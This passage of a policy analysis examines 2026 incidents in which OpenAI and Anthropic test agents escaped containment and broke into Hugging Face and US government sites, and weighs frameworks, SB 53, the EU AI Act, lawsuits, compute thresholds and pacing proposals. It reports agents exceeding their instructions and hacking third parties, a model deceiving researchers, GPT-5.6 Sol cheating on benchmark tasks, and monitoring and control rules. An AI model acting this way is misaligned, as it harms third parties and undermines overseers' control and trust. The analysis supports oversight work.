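OpenAI disclosed more incidents on 25 September. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that agents searching American government websites that summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. These incidents don't seem to have exposed anything secret.

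Most of this information comes from the companies, but OpenAI asked the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, published a separate report on the models' behaviour.

### Company frameworks and unreleased models

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for models with "Critical" capability. The research model was not in that category, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, as the company's first Critical model. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts saw the Hugging Face attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had already reached the critical level for hacking.

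Any framework based on capability thresholds can fail in this way. A company tests a model to find out what it can do, but the strictest precautions start only after the tests show that the model is dangerous. A model that hacks much better than its developer expects may therefore take its first hacking test under precautions meant for a weaker one. The obvious remedy is to prepare for the greatest ability the model could plausibly have. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Opus 4 had passed the company's threshold for biological weapons.

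OpenAI had also left some protections off on purpose. The commercial versions of its models refuse many hacking requests, and a test with those refusals in place would have measured the refusals more than the models' hacking ability. Leaving the protections off is sound practice if the test environment is secure, and developers are expected to do it under the European code of practice, but it makes an escape much more dangerous. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

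OpenAI had less reason to do without monitoring. It already used AI systems to check its models' reasoning for signs of misconduct during much of its training and internal work, but it did not use them in this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This probably overstates somewhat how well monitoring would have worked at the time, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what to look for. Still, monitors would not have spoiled the test, and the framework had not led the company to use them.

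One team at OpenAI had noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July the security team opened an investigation into related problems, but the people leading it did not understand the significance of what the agents had been doing. They fixed the faults they knew about and allowed the hacking tests to resume.

The New York Times published a less charitable account on 29 September, based on company emails. As Duball summarises it, OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the attack, and executives called for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. A few emails may give a one-sided picture, and both accounts could be true. But if executives had the warnings and chose speed, a better-written framework would have helped only by giving somebody the authority to stop the tests.

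OpenAI has since written rules for this, which require monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. When a monitor raises the most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

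These rules constrain research as well as sales, because they can interrupt an experiment before anyone knows the result. OpenAI can still change them. The company promised to revise its framework and conceded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the existing one.

In February, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, five months before it discovered its own break-ins. In mid-August it argued that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The OECD summary mentions a temporary halt in training after the incidents, along with stronger security and organisational changes. The two accounts are compatible if the halt was short or covered only some of the work.

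### California's reporting duty

SB 53 covers models that a developer has not released, so the break-ins did not fall outside it merely because they happened in testing. The difficulty is its definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

1. someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk results in actual harm, where a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
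3. the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Neither company reported injuries, and the damage at Hugging Face was far below $1 billion. That leaves the fourth part, which excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out. OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking but not an escape from the test, so the exclusion may not apply. OpenAI could still argue that the agents broke through its controls without deceiving anyone, or that the incident did not show a higher risk of catastrophe. The second argument would be awkward because OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" about loss of control.

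The public can't easily find out whether either company filed a report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. The state is due to start publishing anonymous summaries in 2027. OpenAI did tell the public two days after its security alert, much sooner than the 15 days the law allows, but it had little choice by then because Hugging Face had announced the attack and was investigating it.

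Anthropic's case exposes a different gap. The 15 days run from the discovery of an incident, so a company that doesn't search its records has nothing to report. Anthropic discovered its break-ins only when it searched its records in July, though the earliest dated from April. Requiring companies to review test records regularly would close this gap, and Anthropic's large review suggests that this would be practical.

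### Testing and the AI Act's research exemption

The European dispute is about whether the AI Act applied to the break-ins at all. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Constantin reports that several lawyers argued in October that this exemption covered the break-ins.

The Commission may answer that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research, according to people Bloomberg interviewed, as reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Article 55 gives this some support, because its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers those that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. If the exemption covered everything that happens before release, the word "development" would have very little effect in that article.

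The companies can reply that Article 55 concerns models a provider has put on the market. On this reading, the provider must consider how it developed those models, but a research model that never leaves the laboratory is exempt. The text supports this argument better for OpenAI's research model, which the company shut down and encrypted after the attack.

The exemption for testing before release is a less convincing defence for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given some customers access to GPT-5.6 in late June, and the American government had cleared a broad launch by 8 July, two days before the agents turned to Hugging Face. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in Europe by then, the exemption would no longer cover it, and the Commission could ask whether OpenAI's risk assessment for that model had considered what its agents might do in internal tests. Anthropic has a stronger case because its incidents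 happened in testing before deployment, but it too would have to show this for each model.

The Act also denies the exemption to "testing in real world conditions". It uses that phrase for a company's planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, so the phrase would be difficult to apply to agents that escaped into the real world by accident.

Both companies signed the code of practice, which does cover development, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act to activities the Act exempts. Another possible objection is that the Commission's power to fine these companies began on 2 August, after the break-ins that both had disclosed in July. The underlying duties, however, were already a year old.

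In its October requests for information, the Commission asked providers of the most advanced models whether those models run in environments they cannot break out of. It also asked whether the incidents had affected any organisation based in the EU. Hugging Face is an American company with French founders and an office in Paris, so the answer may depend on which of its systems the agents entered.

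By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which Bloomberg's sources expected to begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. A formal investigation could settle what the exemption means, but probably not quickly, because either company could challenge an unfavourable decision in court.

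The exemption serves a reasonable purpose by letting researchers build and test things without the paperwork meant for products. Lawmakers could keep it for nearly all research and still require developers of the most capable models to contain them. A small model being tested at a university is unlikely to break into a company's systems by accident.

### What governments had been promised

None of the eight White House commitments of 2023 covered a model attacking a third party during a test. The commitments encouraged the kind of testing that went wrong, but were written on the assumption that the danger would come from users or intruders.

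The Seoul commitments were better on this point because they covered development, but they relied on each company's own thresholds. OpenAI's thresholds were those in its framework, under which the research model had not been classed as Critical. The September 2026 accord deals with hacking by models, but the companies signed it only after the break-ins.

The promise to share information with governments may have had some effect. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration" that it would delay Astra. But by August OpenAI also had a more pressing reason to keep officials informed, because the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

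### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI restrained itself several times between July and September without a legal order. The question is whether its own written rules or public pressure caused this.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Reason OpenAI gave | Threshold it cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | Pause reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible hacking ability | Critical |
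| 7 August | Treat Astra as possibly Critical and monitor all its use of tools | Early evidence about its hacking ability | Critical |
| Late September | Pause training of its latest models again | It needed "additional safeguards" | None in the reported statement |
| 28 September | Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" | None in the reported statement |

The first pause was narrower than headlines suggested. OpenAI confirmed in August that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, but customer products and other research continued. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. The company said the new safeguards had caused great cost and delay. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports expert estimates that the computing power for investigating the attack alone cost $4 million to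 $15 million.

The written framework probably played a part here. It requires safeguards during development, and the possible Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra triggered extra monitoring at that stage. Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI could have left the rating for later. OpenAI still put Astra on sale 27 days after concluding that it might be Critical, with what the company described as much stronger protections.

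OpenAI was also under strong public pressure in the same weeks. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked it for "radical transparency" and $100 million in computing power for cyber defence, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports. Other executives demanded details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and OpenAI published a full technical report in August. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial reason to look careful. These pressures and the framework pushed OpenAI in the same direction, so we can't tell from the August decisions what the framework would have achieved alone.

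The September decisions look less like the result of a written rule. OpenAI announced its second pause within hours of disclosing the incidents on government websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* also links the pause to an internal research model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September. If so, OpenAI acted on a new containment failure as well as on bad publicity. The escape came after August's new security requirements, which were evidently not enough or not yet in place everywhere.

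OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in the additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. It named no test that the safeguards had to pass, so outsiders would have had no standard for judging whether it had restarted too early.

Two days after the second pause became public, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Gangwar (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, and that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October.

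The announcement came the day before the White House meeting at which OpenAI's president signed the accord, so the timing was convenient. But the Wall Street Journal broke the news, and the company's researchers had raised their concerns before the public knew anything about this model's behaviour. That suggests the company acted on its own judgment, at a time when another incident would have been very embarrassing. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against models that act against their developer's wishes, and it may have influenced that judgment, though Jain's reported remarks don't mention it.

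Comparing the two Astra models shows how limited the written threshold was. GPT-6 Astra passed the framework's highest threshold for hacking and went on sale. OpenAI held back the model's successor because it fell short of an unpublished standard. That standard was stricter than the written threshold in this case, which is to the company's credit, but its executives can relax it without publishing anything.

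The setback to OpenAI was moderate. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the tests of the next version, appeared on 17 November. If GPT-6.1 would otherwise have launched in October, OpenAI went without an improved model for two to seven weeks, about as long as Anthropic chose to delay its next round of pretraining.

The government added little pressure. President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", though he had just agreed with President Xi Jinping of China to share information about AI dangers. Journalists, other companies, lawmakers and the developers' own staff gave the developers more reason for restraint. They could apply this pressure because Hugging Face had noticed the attack and announced it. Such pressure would be much weaker after an incident that only the developer knew about.

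### Courts and the consumer regulator

OpenAI also faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed it in San Francisco Superior Court, Duball reports, citing Wired. They allege that the attack violated California's computer fraud law, and they rely on SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by pointing out that the agents acted on their own.

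Another California law, AB 316, supports that argument more directly. Since January 2026 it has barred the developers and users of an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Plaintiffs must still prove the rest of their case, and laws against hacking usually require intent or knowledge. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, notes in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the offence is to "knowingly hack a website".

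No one at OpenAI seems to have known about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The plaintiffs' best evidence may therefore be what employees knew earlier, especially about the unauthorised internet access in late May and the warnings in the emails. This evidence would support a claim of negligence more easily than one of deliberate hacking. A court could consider it without deciding whether OpenAI had broken its own framework, though a judge might treat the framework as a sign of what a careful developer should do.

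Federal and state officials have turned to consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, in an inquiry that began that summer and reportedly covers safety incidents and safeguards. The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Florida had sued OpenAI in June, before the break-ins, and eight more states sued in October, alleging that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not.

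This is the kind of enforcement Marchant hoped would give soft law some force, but it doesn't fit the break-ins well. Hugging Face complains that OpenAI's agents entered its servers, which would be just as serious if OpenAI had never promised anyone that its tests were secure.

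## Whether rules can keep pace with AI

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its first duties for high-risk systems will not begin until December 2027, 40 months later, because the Digital Omnibus delayed them. AI hardware gives one measure of how much can change in that time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the AI computing power the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months.

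If the amount of computing power that companies add each quarter keeps doubling every nine months, it will be about 22 times as large when the duties begin as it was when the Act entered into force, 40 months earlier.

| Stage of the AI Act | Months after entry into force | Growth in computing power added per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models begin, August 2025 | 12 | 2.5 times |
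| Original date for most high-risk duties, August 2026 | 24 | 6.3 times |
| New date for stand-alone high-risk systems, December 2027 | 40 | 22 times |
| New date for AI in regulated products, August 2028 | 48 | 40 times |

The last two rows assume that growth won't slow, but it may. Growth was about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If the doubling time lengthened to a year from December 2026, the figure for December 2027 would be about 17 instead of 22.

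Chip sales are a crude measure, since many of the new chips will serve existing customers and never train a model. The capacity of the largest data centre is a better guide to what a developer can use for one training run. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025. At that pace it would grow more than 50-fold before the high-risk duties begin.

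Some rules go out of date more slowly. A hiring program that unfairly rejects women does the same harm on faster chips, so a duty to test it for bias will still make sense in 2027. Delaying that duty harms the applicants the program unfairly rejects in the meantime. Rules about frontier models go out of date faster because the dangers depend on what the newest models can do.

### Progress on tests

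ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. When it appeared in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November. That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, so the fairest measure of progress is the rise from under 1% to 79% in eight months. Over the same period, the European Commission cited its first harmonised standard under the AI Act.

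A better-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that gives skilled people and AI models the same tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon means the model can do about half the tasks that take an expert two hours, though it usually finishes them much faster.

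Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, when the best measured model managed about five hours, Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a newer model had reached about 12 hours, and the forecast already looked too low. In November METR published an update with longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow 22-fold in the 16 months by which lawmakers postponed the first high-risk duties.

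The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a plausible systematic error in the human task times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Equal proportional increases in the horizon also aren't equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that moving from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones.

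METR is also running out of suitable tests. In its report on the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), it writes that the relevant abilities are "getting harder to measure". Only five of the 228 tasks in its older set take people 16 hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem by cheating on some of the tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 if it left those runs out, and over 270 if it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

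Models do worse where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark projections with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI's performance on their own staff's work. For an 80% chance of success, Naam projects a horizon of 26.7 hours from the benchmarks in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes. Real projects are messier than METR's tasks and may include some that nobody could have finished, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Even so, a gap that large is a good reason not to assume that a model that can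 do "a week of work" can do a week of any employee's job.

It is less reassuring about security. Success at breaking into a server can be checked, so the faster trend is probably the better guide to hacking, where several safeguards failed in 2026.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own progress

These comparisons all assume that progress continues at its recent rate. Progress could become much faster if AI takes over the research that produces better AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Evidence from the leading developers on this is conflicting.

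In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI development, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of model capability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

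A month later, METR published contrary evidence, estimating that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. The main figure behind the estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement on an index of benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

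The estimate depends a good deal on how METR calculated it. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. At 1.1 times, a year contains about 13 months of progress at the old pace, which a legislature would hardly notice, while at 2.9 times it contains almost three years. Readers can't narrow the range because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

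Both companies' results could be right. AI may help more at Anthropic than at Google, or Anthropic's index may rise for reasons largely unrelated to real research. Google DeepMind's position also changed quickly. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. The company may have seen new evidence since October, or he may have used the term more loosely than the report did.

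The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, has drawn the strongest conclusion. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. Before this update, even the author who expected it soonest gave only even odds of its arrival before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one developer. That is a narrow basis for moving a forecast by years, and the range of METR's figures shows how uncertain any such estimate is. But regulators can't safely assume that progress will be slow, because the AI Act's high-risk duties begin only at the end of 2027, the year in which these forecasters expect such AI to arrive.

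In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will determine how quickly AI has an effect. A hospital has to buy a system, retrain its staff and settle who is liable before the system changes anyone's treatment. If they are right, rule-makers have more time than one would infer from benchmarks, and should use it to reform institutions and make society more resilient. The argument is persuasive for hiring, lending and medicine, where somebody has to adopt the technology first, but less persuasive for the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, where the victims were harmed without adopting anything.

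### Thresholds in computing power

Several laws cover models based on the number of calculations used to train them. These thresholds are the clearest example of a technical detail that goes out of date. The AI Act presumes a systemic risk above 10²⁵ calculations, while President Biden's 2023 order and California's SB 53 set the threshold at 10²⁶.

A common estimate of the number of calculations needed to train a model is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the model and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. The six comes from about two calculations per parameter to process each token and four to learn from it. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, above the European threshold and below the American one.

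Lawmakers had good reasons to choose this measure. A developer can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Training on this scale costs tens of millions of dollars, so the threshold spares universities and small companies. The amount of computation used in training also tracked general ability fairly well at the time. The European threshold was low enough to include GPT-4, which outsiders thought had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train. The American threshold was above any known model in 2023, so it would apply only to the next generation.

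Over time, a fixed threshold becomes both too broad and too narrow. As computing gets cheaper, it covers more models that are far from the frontier. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Developers also learn to reach the same performance with less computation, so capable models can fall below the threshold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate has held since August 2024, a developer could now match a 10²⁵ model of that time with about an eleventh of the computation, far below the threshold.

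An early example is R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that matched OpenAI's best available model on many mathematics and programming tests in January 2025. R1 was an improved version of DeepSeek-V3, which uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula puts V3's training computation at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. R1's gains over V3 came largely from reinforcement learning, which added relatively little computation.

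SB 53 counts the computation used for reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, and the AI Act's introductory text also counts the computation used to produce artificial training data. Neither counts the computation used to run a model after training. This inference computation can be large, and a model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or works with better tools. On ARC-AGI-3, a different test setup raised Astra's score by 30 percentage points without further training, so a threshold based on training computation would treat the model the same under both setups.

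The European Commission can use a delegated act to change the threshold or add benchmarks and other indicators. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, or six if they ask for an extension. The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it, for example after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. Designating a model is more useful against one like R1, because lowering the threshold would also bring in dozens of harmless models. But officials must first notice the model and build a case, and the AI Office was short of experts. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature will have to pass them.

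Senator Warner's bill avoids the problem by defining a frontier model by its performance, but performance is hard to measure. If a law applied to models with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been exempt or covered depending on how the testers scored its cheating. A sensible arrangement would use a low computation threshold only to decide which models a developer has to test, and would base the strictness of further duties on the results. Most models would then need only a cheap test, but the Commission or a similar body would still have to spot capable small models below the threshold.

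### When easy revision helps

Anthropic has revised its safety policy often enough to keep pace with AI. The policy went through at least eight versions from September 2023 to May 2026, or one every four or five months on average, and another followed in July. At Epoch AI's rate, the computing power added each quarter grows only about 40% in that time. But Anthropic dropped the policy's pause commitment along the way, so a rule can keep up with the technology and still restrain its developers less.

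Few people now regret that the National Institutes of Health loosened their rules on recombinant DNA. The agency was responding to evidence that the danger was small, and it had no product to sell. At Anthropic, by contrast, the models had become more capable, and officials responsible for the company's revenue proposed changing its rules, partly because of competition. Rules that are easy to revise work well when new evidence about the danger prompts the revision, but they are more likely to be weakened when the burden of compliance prompts it and the people who bear that burden decide.

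One remedy would be to make safeguards easier to tighten than to loosen. A company could strengthen its safeguards immediately but would have to give 90 days' public notice, or get an independent body's consent, before relaxing them. With the notice requirement, Anthropic would have had to announce its narrower security standard of May 2025 in mid-February, when outsiders could still have objected. The notice that SB 53 requires comes only after the company has made its decision.

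This would have drawbacks. A company might have to keep a mistaken rule for three months, such as a filter that stopped vaccine researchers from getting answers. More seriously, a company that knows it can't easily withdraw a promise may promise less to begin with. That objection is weaker where a law or code sets the minimum content of those promises, as the European code of practice partly does.

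### Proposals to slow development

Developers could slow down if rule-makers can't go much faster. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools that can "deliberately pace" automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes this to mean controlling when AIs above a certain level of capability arrive. This is a milder demand than a pause. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes a reading that compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car.

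Dario Amodei took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, and that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He wanted embedded evaluators, joint governance of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination between the United States and China. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

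According to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*, David Sacks replied that Anthropic could go ahead, since "you guys are the frontier", and should stop pretending to need anyone's permission. Anthropic's own delay in November supported his point. But a leader that waits much longer may lose its place, and in the race model a team that slows down alone reduces its chance of winning without making its rivals any safer. Agreeing with those rivals to slow down may also break competition law, though Saunders notes that a bill to address this was already in Congress.

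Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but asks why the head of the company winning the race should decide its speed. This is a fair question about voluntary pacing, and it is also an argument for legislation, which Amodei outlined at the end of November. He wants risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block risky training. His most original proposal is a legal "speed limit" that would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

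If each much stronger model were needed to build the next, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four such steps a year, and a 60-day wait about six, however good AI became at research. At present the wait would slow progress less than these figures suggest, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. The limit would therefore greatly slow an explosive acceleration while having little effect on ordinary progress, as its supporters intend.

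Anthropic is trying a shorter version on itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving the capabilities of future ones. That would allow 26 steps a year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the most dangerous level of capability is six generations away. Six waits of 14 days would then add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

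Either version would also need careful definitions. A developer could make many small improvements, none large enough to produce what counts as a much stronger model. Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. The rule would be easy to bypass without somebody inside the company to check.

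Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan was received coolly outside Anthropic. Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company wants rules that protect it from competitors. Risk assessments and resident evaluators do cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one. The speed limit, however, would bind the leaders first and give the companies behind them time to catch up. Congress could address much of this objection by exempting developers well behind the frontier.

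Other critics think the plan asks for too little. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China. Lifland therefore proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed, development would resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

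Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted such an agreement. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and ban some dangerous research while keeping today's AI applications available. Because the two governments don't trust each other, much of the proposal concerns verification. As described above, better algorithms would gradually weaken a limit on training computation, so the parties would have to lower it over time. So far the two governments have agreed on much less. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

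Some company leaders have offered to pause if everybody else does. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Such an offer requires nothing of a company until everyone else agrees, and a single refusal prevents that. If six developers each had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, all six would agree only 53% of the time. With ten developers, the figure falls to 35%. The offers would be more useful if they specified which companies had to join, when the pause would start, which activities would stop and who would inspect. Developers could then see who had not agreed. Without those details, each developer can sincerely say that it is waiting for the others.

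Britain wants to start with an agreement between governments. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

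The G20 includes both the United States and China, which is an advantage over agreements among Western allies. But it works by consensus, so either country could reduce the text to general principles like those signed at Dumfries House. The duty to disclose incidents is the most promising part, because Anthropic found its own break-ins only after OpenAI had admitted to one, and a government can tell whether it has received a report. A parliamentary committee asked for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first. If the negotiations take all of 2027, the computing power added each quarter will have grown about 2.5-fold again before Parliament considers binding rules.
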